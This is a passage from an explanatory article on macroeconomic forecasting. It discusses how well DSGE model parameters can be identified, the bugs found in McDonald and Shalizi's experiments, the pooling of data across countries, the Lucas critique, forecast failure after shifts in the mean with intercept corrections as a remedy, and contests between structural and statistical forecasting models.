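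Smets and Wouters's published estimates look more precise than this because their Bayesian method adds prior information. For the parameters describing behaviour and technology, Iskrev's intervals from the data alone were on average 84% wider than the published ones. The interval was 162% wider for wage stickiness and only 3% wider for price stickiness, but the precision of the price stickiness estimate depends on the assumed curvature of 10. The priors may not be right either, since *Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for DSGE Models* reports that loosening them improved the model's fit.

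Weak identification harms forecasts less than it harms parameter estimates. Economists calculate the likelihood of a DSGE model from its one-quarter-ahead forecast errors, so parameter values with nearly the same likelihood usually give similar forecasts. By the rough rule, estimating the model's few parameters adds little to the forecast error if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the estimates can take strange values that compensate for its faults.

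### McDonald and Shalizi's experiments

McDonald and Shalizi reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in their 2022 preprint. They simulated centuries of data from the Smets-Wouters model, then re-estimated its parameters from samples of 100 to 1,100 quarters, repeating the exercise 100 times. These conditions were highly favorable, because the model was exactly right about the artificial economy, the rules governing that economy stayed fixed for 275 years, and the search for the best parameters started from the true ones.

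The average forecast error fell until there were about 400 quarters of data, then levelled off slightly above the error of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. Only the forecasts of hours worked became as good as that forecaster's. Some parameter estimates settled on wrong values, and the estimate for labour supply was about 93% too low. McDonald and Shalizi inferred that more data would never recover the true values, even though forecasts improved fairly quickly at first.

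Their other experiment used real US data with the series labels swapped. Swapping two series in a VAR rearranges the coefficients but leaves the forecasts unchanged. A structural model gives each series its own role, so swapping them should make its forecasts much worse. Shalizi (2022), in the blog post *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, compared this to swapping the animals in a predator-prey model so that the hares eat the lynxes.

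Seven series can be put in 5,040 orders. McDonald and Shalizi fitted the model to every one, using 200 quarters for estimation and the next 51 for testing. In some orders the model received wages as output, or consumption as wages. How often a wrong order won depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Wrong orders that beat the right one |
|---|---|
| Average percentage change in squared forecast error | about 38% |
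| Squared forecast error relative to each series' variance | about 51% |
| Likelihood of the test data | 8% |
| Fit to the estimation data, including the priors | 0% |

The last measure is biased towards the right order, because Smets and Wouters chose the priors with that order in mind. The first two measures come from a single test period that includes the 2008–09 recession, which the correctly labelled model forecast badly. When a model does badly in one unusual period, many alternatives can beat it by luck.

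### Errors in the code

The economist Joshua Brault read McDonald and Shalizi's code and reported two mistakes, in a thread that the blogger himaginary reproduced. One was in the simulation, which drew each random shock with the correct standard deviation but then multiplied it by that standard deviation again in the model equations. A shock that should have had a standard deviation of 0.5 got 0.25, and one that should have had 0.2 got 0.04. The artificial economy therefore fluctuated far too little, and the relative sizes of its shocks were wrong. Brault confirmed this by simulating output growth with the same parameters in Dynare, the standard software for DSGE models, and getting much larger fluctuations.

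The mistake explains one of the paper's apparent failures. The estimated shock sizes looked far too small because they were roughly the squares of the values the paper treated as true. But the shocks in the simulated data were also the squared sizes, so the estimates were fairly accurate.

The other mistake was in the code that solves the model. It used the same parameter for firms' fixed costs and for the central bank's response to inflation, which are unrelated. Brault did not know how much this affected the results.

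Other economists doubted the findings because of their own experience. On the Dynare forum, one user said that fitting DSGE models to simulated data had usually worked well. Another cited similar tests by Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe in 2012 that had run into no problems. A third thought the results were largely known already, since economists routinely fix some parameters that the data contain little information about. The economist Alex Tabarrok had publicised the paper enthusiastically in *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models*, but added a correction that such simulation tests were not new.

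McDonald thanked Brault and seemed, to himaginary, to accept the criticism. In December 2022 Shalizi added a note to the blog post saying that bugs affected all the paper's numerical results and that a corrected version would follow. Shalizi still expected the general pattern to hold, because Kydland and Prescott's older, simpler DSGE model from 1982 had behaved similarly with off-the-shelf code. As of July 2026 the post had no corrected results.

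The figures of 400 quarters, 93% and 38% therefore can't support a conclusion either way. The claim that some parameters are very hard to estimate still has support, because Iskrev reached the same conclusion using a different method and also found the labour supply parameter among the hardest. The claim that centuries of data would not help looks wrong. If the parameters are identified, as Iskrev's earlier test indicates, the limits on their standard errors should be about 62% lower with 1,100 quarters of data than with 156.

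The label-swapping result is harder to judge. The test used real data, so the oversized correction to the simulated shocks does not affect it, but the mix-up between fixed costs and the central bank's response may. Someone needs to rerun it with corrected code, preferably over several test periods. Trying it on other DSGE models would also be useful.

### Borrowing data from other countries

Instead of waiting for more American data, economists can use data from other countries. Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, estimated several kinds of model this way, each with one set of parameters for all countries. They used 27 countries for the Smets-Wouters model and about 50 for the simpler models, which need fewer data series. For the simpler models, this raised the number of observations from roughly 300 to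 3,000. They used revised data to forecast US output growth from late 2008 to early 2020.

Pooling reduced the RMSE by an average of 12% for autoregressions and VARs, and by about 24% for the Smets-Wouters model. The RMSEs one quarter ahead were:

| Model | US data only | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| AR, two past values | 2.53 | 2.57 |
| VAR, four past values | 2.99 | 2.37 |
| Neural network, about 17,000 parameters | 3.46 | 2.35 |
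| Smets-Wouters, estimated without priors | 3.83 | 3.05 |
| Smets-Wouters, original Bayesian estimates | 2.79 | – |

Of the three statistical models, the one with the fewest parameters was the most accurate on US data and the least accurate on pooled data. One would expect this if the larger models did worse on US data because there was too little of it.

The 24% result for Smets-Wouters is less impressive than it looks. Fen and Undavia estimated the model without priors, which made the US-only version unusually poor. The original Bayesian estimates, also based on US data alone, beat the pooled version at every horizon from one to five quarters, so in this test Smets and Wouters's priors improved the forecasts more than data from 26 extra countries did. The difference between 3.83 and 2.79 is also much too large for the rough rule to explain. Flaws in the model or a poor search for the best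 parameters probably contributed.

Pooling also assumes that all the countries share the same parameters. Pesaran and Smith objected in 1995 that a pooled estimate is an average that may not describe any of the countries. Pooling therefore reduces estimation error but introduces some bias.

In the earlier growth example, estimating one coefficient from 200 quarters added 0.02 to the squared error. Pooling data from 27 countries reduces this, but by less than a factor of 27, because recessions tend to hit many countries at once. If the explanatory variable and the noise in growth each have a correlation of 0.3 between countries, the 27 contain about as much information as eight independent ones. Estimation then adds 0.0025, which is 0.0175 less. Pooling improves the forecast as long as the typical effect in the United States differs from the world average by less than 0.13 points (the square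 root of 0.0175). The whole effect in that example was only 0.2 points, so countries can differ quite a lot before pooling makes the forecast worse.

Fen and Undavia tested the assumption by leaving the United States out of the estimation. The Smets-Wouters model then forecast US growth about 9% better than when they included it. They suspected that the old American data had made the forecasts worse, since few other countries had data from before 1995. They also suspected that an economy may resemble other economies of the same period more than its own past. But when they kept the United States and dropped all data from before 1995, forecasts improved up to three quarters ahead and got slightly worse beyond that. They called the evidence inconclusive.

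The pooled parameters are hard to believe. The estimated share of firms unable to choose a new price each quarter rose from 66% with US data to 95% with pooled data, which lengthens the average wait between price changes from nine months to more than four and a half years. The central bank's response to inflation came out at exactly 1, and two other parameters at exactly 0.01, which suggests that the search had hit the limits of its permitted range. Fen and Undavia took the better forecasts as a sign that pooling had made the parameters more reliable. It seems more likely that these values helped forecast growth in that period without describing how firms or central banks behave.

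## What happens to forecasts when the economy changes

Data from earlier decades or other countries improve a forecast only if the relationships in those data still hold. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that many of these relationships break down when policy changes, because people's decisions depend on what they expect policymakers to do. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is mainly about predicting the effects of policies, and it explains only some large forecast errors.

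### The Lucas critique

Economists in the 1970s evaluated policies with large models of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ stands for coefficients estimated from past data. To compare policies, they put different paths for $x_t$ into the equation and left $\theta$ alone. But the coefficients summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and what firms charge. These decisions depend on expectations, and expectations depend on how policymakers usually behave. If $\lambda$ describes the policy rule, the coefficients are really $\theta(\lambda)$. A new rule changes them along with $x_t$, so an economist who changes only $x_t$ gets the wrong answer.

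Lucas's most important example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The main forecasting models all contained this trade-off, and simulations with them implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how such a trade-off could appear in the data even though no government could use it.

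In Lucas's model, each seller sees the price in one market but not the general price level. When that price rises, the seller can't tell whether demand for the product has grown, which would justify producing more, or whether all prices are rising. Sellers therefore treat part of any unexpected rise as a real increase in demand. If inflation varies randomly around an average of $\pi$, output is

$$y_t = \bar{y}_t + b\,(\text{inflation}_t - \pi)$$

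where $\bar{y}_t$ is normal output.

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In years when inflation reached 4%, output was 1% above normal and unemployment was low. A line fitted to these years implies that 6% inflation would keep output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them and output returns to normal. The slope $b$ can also fall if policy makes the general price level more erratic, because sellers learn to respond less to any price rise.

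In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. Lucas noted that estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

These mistakes can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment, implicitly assuming that firms thought the credit was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that lasts a year on average and then disappears for five. Firms would hurry to use it, and the effect on investment would be about 4.5 times as large, or somewhat less if investment takes time to adjust.

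Lucas thought his critique was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. While the policy rule stays the same, so does $\theta(\lambda)$, and a fitted equation can forecast well even if nobody knows why it holds. But a tax surcharge that people know to be temporary, for example, changes their spending habits at once, so it can spoil even a forecast for the next quarter.

Lucas also noticed that forecasters did not fully trust their own equations. They ignored data from before 1947 and re-estimated often. If an equation had recently been predicting too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error. Forecasts from the Wharton model, one of the large American models, were more accurate with these intercept adjustments than without them. Lucas concluded that the coefficients drift, so a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing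 policies over the long run.

### "Incredible" restrictions

In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Christopher Sims (1980) objected to the same models for a different reason. To separate supply from demand, an economist has to assume that some variables affect one and not the other. The Federal Reserve and economists at MIT built a model with more than 90 variables treated as coming from outside the economy, yet most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Sims called the claims used to justify leaving out the others "incredible".

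Once people form expectations, almost anything that affects one side of a market can also affect the other. For example, frost in Brazil damages the coffee crop, and Americans who read about it may stock up before the price rises. The frost can therefore affect demand as well as supply, even though it probably doesn't change how much Americans like coffee.

Sims still thought the large models were useful for forecasting. False restrictions may even improve forecasts, since they leave fewer parameters to estimate. He expected model builders to notice and remove restrictions that were false enough to ruin the fit. But since the restrictions had little justification, he proposed doing without them, and estimated a six-variable VAR in which every variable could affect every other.

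Sims agreed with Lucas that choosing a new policy rule requires a model of expectations, but thought that policymakers spend most of their time applying a rule they already have. For example, a central bank that already tries to keep prices stable has to work out which interest rate will achieve this now. It can use a fitted model because it isn't changing its rule. Similarly, if a sales tax has varied for reasons unrelated to the market, a fitted relation can predict the effect of changing it again.

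If policy continues as before, neither argument gives a forecaster much reason to prefer a structural model or to avoid one. Lucas's critique doesn't apply, and Sims's doubts about the restrictions matter only if the restrictions add more forecast error through bias than they remove by making the estimates more precise.

### Which errors make forecasts fail

In the 1970s, British forecasters did not expect high inflation and stagnation to arrive together. They later missed a surge in consumer spending in the mid-1980s and underestimated the severity of the early 1990s recession. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, call such an episode a forecast failure if the errors are significantly larger than the model's past performance suggested. A poor model need not fail under this definition. If it omits an important variable but the economy stays the same,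 its forecasts will be about as inaccurate as they were in the past.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, splits the forecast error of a VAR into eight parts. Consider the simplest case, a single variable with a long-run mean of $\mu$ and persistence of $\phi$. After the forecast date $T$, these change to $\mu^*$ and $\phi^*$. The error $h$ periods ahead then includes

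$$\big(1 - (\phi^*)^h\big)(\mu^* - \mu) \;+\; \big((\phi^*)^h - \phi^h\big)(y_T - \mu)$$

The first term comes from the change in the mean and always has the same sign. The second comes from the change in persistence. It depends on whether the variable is currently above or below its old mean, so over many forecasts it averages out to zero. The full list is:

| Source of error | Does it push forecasts in one direction? |
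|---|---|
| Change in the long-run mean | Yes |
| Change in persistence | No |
| Wrong long-run mean in the model | Yes, but freely estimating the intercept usually prevents it |
| Wrong dynamics in the model | No |
| Imprecise estimate of the mean | Sometimes by chance, but not on average |
| Imprecise estimate of persistence | No |
| Inaccurate starting figure | It can, until the figure is revised |
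| New shocks | No |

Hendry concludes that changes in the mean are the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Other sources of error also make forecasts less accurate, but most of them did so in the past too, so the model's past forecast errors already reflect them.

Simulations show how much the mean matters. Clements and Hendry generated data from a two-variable VAR and changed every intercept and coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks, while keeping the long-run means the same. The series looked almost identical to the originals. Moving only the means, by three standard deviations, produced an obvious change.

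In a similar experiment, Hendry reversed the sign of three of a VAR's four coefficients halfway through 120 observations. Statistical tests detected the change less than 25% of the time, even when they used the correct date of the break. This is a problem for anyone using the model to analyse policy, because the effect of one variable on another had reversed and the forecasts showed little sign of it.

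### When average growth falls

Suppose growth averages 3% and half of any gap from this average closes each year. A forecaster has found exactly the right equation:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 3 + 0.5\,(y_t - 3)$$

Average growth then drops to 1% and stays there. Gaps still close by half each year, but towards 1% instead of 3%. Without random shocks, the forecasts would be:

| Year | Actual growth | Equation | No-change rule |
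|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Year of the drop | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One year later | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two years later | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Neither method predicts the drop in growth to 1%. Afterwards, the no-change rule is right, but the equation's forecasts are 1 point too high every year because it always predicts that growth will recover halfway to 3%.

If shocks with a variance of $\sigma^2$ are added, the equation's mean squared error in stable times is $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible. The no-change rule doesn't account for the tendency of gaps to close, so its error is one-third larger, at $\frac{4}{3}\sigma^2$. After the drop, the equation's error rises to $\sigma^2 + 1$, while the no-change rule's stays at $\frac{4}{3}\sigma^2$. The no-change rule is then more accurate if $\sigma^2$ is below 3, which is a standard deviation of less than about 1.7 points.

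The equation's bias grows with the horizon, reaching 1.5 points after two years and eventually nearly 2. But the no-change rule also gets worse further ahead, and the two effects balance exactly, so at every horizon the no-change rule forecasts better if the shift in the mean is larger than the standard deviation of growth around its mean.

This doesn't make the no-change rule better in general. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, it forecasts better over the whole record only if more than a third of the forecasts follow a shift that the forecaster has not yet allowed for. But re-estimating the equation alone can take a long time to correct for a shift. After forty years of 3% growth and four years of 1%, average growth in the data is still 2.8%. The Economics Observatory illustrates such repeated errors with the productivity forecasts of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility.

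The equation forecast worse than the no-change rule, which contains no causes, even though the equation's account of growth was correct before the drop and gaps kept closing at the same rate afterwards. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that the same can happen in models with many variables. After a shift, even someone who knew exactly how the economy had worked before it would keep missing in the same direction. VARs and DSGE models are both vulnerable because their forecasts normally return to fixed long-run averages.

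Clements and Hendry describe a case from Britain, where banks began paying interest on current accounts in 1984, which made people want to hold more money in them. A four-variable model of the demand for money, estimated on data up to mid-1985, had fitted well for years. It then repeatedly forecast a fall in inflation-adjusted money holdings while they were rising faster than ever recorded. Almost all the outcomes from 1985 to 1989 fell outside its 95% forecast intervals.

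The model contained a market interest rate but not the new rate on current accounts. Economic theory suggests that people respond to the difference between the two, so a forecaster could have replaced the market rate with that difference and kept the response already estimated. A little more realism would probably have helped a great deal in this case, but only if the forecaster knew which detail to add.

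### Correcting a model after a shift

A forecaster who doesn't know what has changed can still correct for it. The adjustment that Lucas saw forecasters making is called an intercept correction. In its simplest form, the forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the growth example the equation predicts 2% and the latest outcome was 1 point lower than predicted, so the corrected forecast is 1%. Written out, it is

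$$\big[3 + 0.5(y_t - 3)\big] + \big[y_t - 3 - 0.5(y_{t-1} - 3)\big] = y_t + 0.5\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

The outdated average of 3 cancels out. Differencing the equation, which means using it to forecast the change in growth instead of its level, gives the same result.

The correction also adds noise to the forecast, because the latest error includes a random shock that won't recur. The corrected forecast has a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2$, which is worse than the no-change rule and better than the uncorrected equation only if $\sigma^2$ is below 1. Averaging the last four errors reduces this to $1.25\sigma^2$, slightly better than the no-change rule, but the correction then takes longer to adjust fully.

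Castle and colleagues tried corrections on two British series after the 2008 financial crisis. They forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead and the unemployment rate one year ahead. The RMSEs, in percentage points, were:

| Series and model | Uncorrected | Corrected or differenced |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth 2008–11, AR | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GDP growth 2008–11, VAR | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| GDP growth 2008–11, no-change rule | 1.61 | – |
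| Unemployment 2009–14, VAR | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment 2009–14, no-change rule | 1.00 | – |

The corrections reduced the errors for GDP by more than 40%. The corrected models also beat the no-change rule easily, so the coefficients estimated before the crisis were still useful once the models stopped returning to the old average. The corrections only added noise for unemployment, which had no comparable shift.

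Economic theory also improved the unemployment forecasts. GDP fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Castle and colleagues used a relation in which unemployment rises when the real interest rate exceeds the growth rate. Because interest rates had fallen sharply, their relation forecast unemployment far better than one based on growth alone.

These tests cover only 14 quarters and six years. The GDP test also used figures published in July 2011 rather than those available at each forecast date. This matters because a correction copies any mistake in the latest figure into the forecast, and Castle and colleagues accept that data revisions might reduce the benefit.

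The results also depend on how often the forecaster restarts from new data. Clements and Hendry describe a Norwegian study that compared the central bank's model with a rule that assumes growth will stay at its latest rate. Over a single run of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the rule did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three runs of four quarters, the rule did best, since more of its forecasts started after a shift. The comparison favored the bank's model, which Hendry says received the actual future values of variables determined outside the model.

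Corrections can also stop working. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports simulations in which correcting for past errors reduced the mean squared error by about a quarter over the whole sample. But after a sharp fall in persistence, the corrections increased it by 11% to 21%, because past errors were no longer a good guide to future ones. Petropoulos and colleagues describe another option, which is to estimate the model only on recent data. This removes the old average faster but leaves fewer observations for estimating each coefficient.

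None of these methods predicts the shift itself. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, tried to predict the 2021 shift in US inflation by adding a simple model's errors from 1978–79 to its forecast. The result was 6.83%, close to the actual 6.93%. Few forecasters would have chosen those two years beforehand, although Stevanović argues that supply shortages and rising commodity prices already resembled the 1970s by December 2020.

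### Do mean shifts make the Lucas critique irrelevant?

Hendry argues that forecast failures are not evidence for the Lucas critique, because changes in how people respond to policy are hard to detect in forecasts, whereas changes in the mean are obvious. Hendry adds that sensible people who have been surprised by past shifts will use simple rules to form expectations, such as the no-change rule. They won't need a new rule when policy changes, so their behaviour may be more stable than Lucas assumed.

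But a policy change can itself shift the mean, as Hendry acknowledges, and it does in Lucas's own example. The fitted Phillips curve's intercept, $-b\pi$, depends on average inflation, so when average inflation rises from 2% to 6%, the correct intercept falls from −1 to −3 and the old line overpredicts output by 2% every year. An intercept correction would soon fix the forecasts but leave the slope at 0.5, so a finance minister using the corrected model would still conclude that even higher inflation would raise output. Good forecasts after a correction are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to use for policy.

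### Whether "deep" parameters stay fixed

Builders of DSGE models try to answer Lucas's objection by basing the decisions in their models on "deep" parameters of taste and technology, such as households' patience and capital's contribution to output. They hope these parameters stay the same when policy changes.

*How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) estimates a DSGE model of the United States whose parameters can drift over time, and whose households and firms take that drift into account. In the estimates, the Federal Reserve responded much more strongly to inflation after Paul Volcker became its chair in 1979. A DSGE model can accommodate a policy change like this. But the parameters for how rarely firms and workers change prices and wages also moved, with changes becoming more frequent when inflation was high. This is a bigger problem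 because standard DSGE models treat those parameters as fixed.

A change in how often firms reset their prices could greatly affect an inflation forecast. In the Smets-Wouters model, if the share of firms unable to choose a new price each quarter falls from two-thirds to one-half, the response of inflation to costs triples. A forecaster who keeps the old share will underestimate how fast inflation rises when costs go up.

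This share, though, reflects firms' decisions about how often to review their prices, not tastes or technology. Reviewing prices is more worthwhile when inflation is high, so by Lucas's argument we should expect the share to change with policy. The finding is a good reason to model that decision explicitly, but it doesn't show that patience or technology changes over time.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had only 184 quarters of data, so their estimates are imprecise. They also assumed that the typical size of shocks stayed constant. If it changed, the change may appear in their estimates as drift in other parameters.

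It is even harder to tell whether tastes are stable. In Iskrev's calculations, the parameters for patience and labour supply were at most 2.2 times their minimum standard errors. An economist who estimated such a parameter separately on each half of the sample would usually fail to detect even a doubling. Finding no drift is therefore weak evidence that these parameters are fixed.

Estimates can also drift when tastes have not changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez describe an imaginary economy in which people work when young and live off their savings when old. An economist studies it with a standard model in which one household lives forever. The economist's estimate of patience depends on the population's age structure, so it changes when birth rates change, even though each generation is as patient as the last.

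## How structural macroeconomic models have forecast against statistical ones

Theory alone cannot settle whether a structural model's restrictions remove more forecast error than its false assumptions add, so economists compare structural and statistical models' forecasts of the same data. Structural models did poorly in the early comparisons. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared a large model from economists at the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania with equations that predicted each variable only from its own past. The simple equations were generally more accurate outside the estimation period. In the same year Ronald Cooper compared seven quarterly models with autoregressions, and none of the seven was consistently better than the autoregressions.

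In their 2007 paper, Smets and Wouters used their DSGE model to forecast US data from 1990 to 2004, and it compared well with a VAR and a Bayesian VAR. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) say in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* that this result persuaded central bankers to take DSGE forecasts seriously. But the test was not fully out-of-sample, because Smets and Wouters had designed the model and chosen its priors to suit data that ran up to 2004. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) point out in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* that a model's true out-of-sample period begins only after it is built.

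### Good relative accuracy and poor absolute accuracy

Edge and Gürkaynak repeated the comparison with real-time data. They re-estimated the Smets-Wouters model at the date of each Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's forecast, from January 1992 to December 2004, and used it to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates up to eight quarters ahead. They compared these forecasts with the Greenbook's and with those of a Bayesian VAR that used the same seven series and four past values of each.

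The DSGE model's RMSEs were similar to those of the Greenbook and the Bayesian VAR, and often lower. But all three sets of forecasts were poor. They were moderately informative about growth and inflation in the current quarter and almost uninformative from the next quarter onwards, and combining them hardly helped.

Comparisons like this measure only relative accuracy, so the most accurate model may still forecast poorly. Growth and inflation were unusually stable from the mid-1980s until the financial crisis, a period economists call the Great Moderation. James Stock and Mark Watson found that lasting changes in inflation, which forecasters can predict, had shrunk, so most of the remaining variation was temporary and unpredictable.

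Edge and Gürkaynak argue that good monetary policy can cause this. Suppose next year's inflation is

$$\pi_{t+1} = 2 + d_t - r_t + e_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is pressure on prices that the central bank can already see, $r_t$ is the amount by which it lowers inflation through higher interest rates, and $e_{t+1}$ is a surprise. If the bank offsets all the pressure, then $r_t = d_t$ and inflation is 2% plus the surprise. Let the pressure have a standard deviation of 1 point and the surprise one of 0.5. The RMSEs are then:

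| Share of the pressure that the bank offsets | Forecaster who knows the whole equation | Forecaster who always predicts 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the true model is no more accurate than a constant. The bank still needs the true model to know how far to raise interest rates. Edge and Gürkaynak conclude that forecasting ability during the Great Moderation is a bad way to judge models, and that a model that cannot forecast inflation may still give reasonable answers about policy.

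They accept that a wrong model can imply the same lack of predictability, so the argument is as good a defence of a bad model as of a good one. It is also stronger for inflation two years ahead than for next quarter, because interest rates take time to have their full effect.

Good policy also can't be the whole explanation for the poor forecasts. The true model in the last row would forecast 2% every year, but the DSGE model's inflation forecasts moved around, and those movements did not match what happened. Gürkaynak and colleagues checked this by regressing outcomes on forecasts. If a forecaster uses information well, the intercept should be zero and the slope one, so that a forecast 1 point higher goes with an outcome 1 point higher on average. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts failed this test at every horizon, and in every part of the sample except for one-quarter forecasts in the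 late 1990s. Estimation error could produce some of this failure even in a correct model, and most of the statistical models failed too.

### Adding survey forecasts to the model

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, extended the real-time forecasting record of the Smets-Wouters model to 2011 to include the financial crisis. They compared its forecasts with those of the Greenbook and the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about 50 banks, companies and consultancies. They also tried to improve the model by adding survey data.

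Del Negro and Schorfheide added survey data on long-run inflation expectations to a structural model. They let the central bank's inflation target drift and treated the survey answers as measurements of what the households and firms in the model expect. The model's forecasts then return to an average that moves with the surveys instead of a fixed one, so a shift in the average causes smaller errors. This made the forecasts more accurate, as did adding the survey's estimates for the current quarter.

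Adding expected interest rates improved the model's interest rate forecasts but made its growth and inflation forecasts somewhat worse. A likely reason is that the model treats expected low rates as a stimulus, while forecasters may expect low rates because they think the economy will be weak.

Del Negro and Schorfheide were confident enough in the results to propose the DSGE model as the benchmark for other forecasts. Gürkaynak and colleagues tested that proposal.

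### No single best method

Gürkaynak and colleagues used real-time data and estimated every model on the latest 20 years, or 80 quarters. The first forecasts were for early 1992 and the last for 2005 to 2007, depending on the horizon. They stopped before the financial crisis because they thought nobody could expect a model without a housing or financial sector to forecast it. The competitors included an autoregression for each variable, a VAR with only growth, inflation and the interest rate, and the no-change rule. The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the Smets-Wouters model, so a figure below 1 means the statistical method was more accurate:

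| | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, AR | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Growth, VAR | 1.09 | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Growth, no-change rule | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Inflation, AR | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Inflation, VAR | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Inflation, no-change rule | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The autoregression forecast growth best one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model was usually best further out. For inflation, the reverse was true. The autoregression's advantage on inflation was statistically significant at most horizons beyond two quarters, but the two models' growth forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy at any horizon.

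The models' relative accuracy also changed over time. The autoregression was better at forecasting growth in the 1990s, but the DSGE model was better in the 2000s. The DSGE model fell further behind on inflation, possibly because the later forecasts came closer to a genuine out-of-sample test.

The inflation result depends on a choice that has nothing to do with economic theory. Gürkaynak and colleagues also estimated the models on all the data up to each forecast date instead of the latest 20 years. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but for inflation the ranking reverses. In percentage points of quarterly inflation, their figures imply these RMSEs:

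| Model and estimation data | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE, latest 20 years | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DSGE, all data | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| AR, latest 20 years | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AR, all data | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The autoregression forecasts inflation better when it is estimated on less data. Fitted to all the data, it returns to an average that includes the high inflation of the 1970s, and dropping old data removes some of those years. The DSGE model does better with more data because it has more parameters to estimate, and 80 quarters is a short sample for it. The two models are almost equally accurate when each is estimated on the data that suits it. How a model handles the 1970s therefore probably matters more for forecasting inflation than whether it contains households and firms.

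Gürkaynak and colleagues also criticised the usual benchmark, a Bayesian VAR with seven variables. Its RMSE for inflation one quarter ahead was 2.66 times the DSGE model's, and they concluded that VARs of this kind have too many parameters. A weak benchmark would make some earlier results in favour of DSGE models less impressive.

But their Bayesian VAR may also have had a fault. Its priors pull its forecasts towards those of the no-change rule, so it should forecast next quarter's interest rate about as well as that rule does, but its error was nearly ten times as large. Edge and Gürkaynak had found a much smaller difference in accuracy between the DSGE model and a Bayesian VAR with the same seven series. It is safer to conclude that small statistical models are hard to beat and that forecast comparisons should include them.

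Earlier evidence for the euro area is also mixed, according to Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues (2023) in *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models*. They forecast 1990 to 2018 with six DSGE models, from a basic one with three equations to a version of Smets-Wouters with nine data series. Technical choices again affected accuracy. In most cases, removing trends from the data in one standard way gave better forecasts than following the methods of the models' designers.

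### How little a forecasting contest can detect

Most of these comparisons cover about 15 years, which is too short to separate models of similar accuracy. Suppose two models have errors with a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible because both fail to predict the same recessions. If the errors are normally distributed with a variance of about 1, the difference between their squared errors has a variance of $4(1 - 0.8^2) = 1.44$ in each quarter. Over the 56 one-quarter forecasts in the comparison by Gürkaynak and colleagues, the average difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.44/56}$, or 0.16. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap in mean squared error must exceed 0.31, so one RMSE must be about 15% larger than the other.

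The autoregression's 6% lead in forecasting growth one quarter ahead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 400 quarters, or a century, of forecasts. The problem is worse at eight quarters ahead, because successive forecasts cover overlapping periods and are thrown off by most of the same surprises.

Minford, Xu and Zhou, in *How Good are Out of Sample Forecasting Tests on DSGE Models*, used simulations to check how often forecasting tests reject a false model. They generated artificial data from a widely used DSGE model, so they knew the true model, and then tested versions that they had deliberately made false. The tests had weak power, meaning that they often failed to reject the false versions. A badly misspecified DSGE model could still forecast better than an unrestricted VAR.

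A DSGE model with false restrictions can still forecast better than an unrestricted VAR because the VAR has many more coefficients to estimate. By the rough rule used earlier, with 200 quarters of data, false restrictions could bias the DSGE forecasts by about 0.7 points before the VAR forecast equally well. Beating the VAR therefore shows that the restrictions are useful for forecasting in a sample of that length, but it is weak evidence that households and firms behave as the model assumes.

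Minford and colleagues found that another test, indirect inference, was much better at detecting false models. The economist simulates data from the DSGE model, fits a simple statistical model to both the simulated and the real data, and checks whether the two sets of coefficients are close enough. A DSGE model that passed this test would almost certainly forecast better than the VAR, but one that forecast better than the VAR would not necessarily pass. Indirect inference is therefore a better way than a forecasting contest to check whether a model's account of the economy is right.

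### Does one forecast contain information that another lacks?

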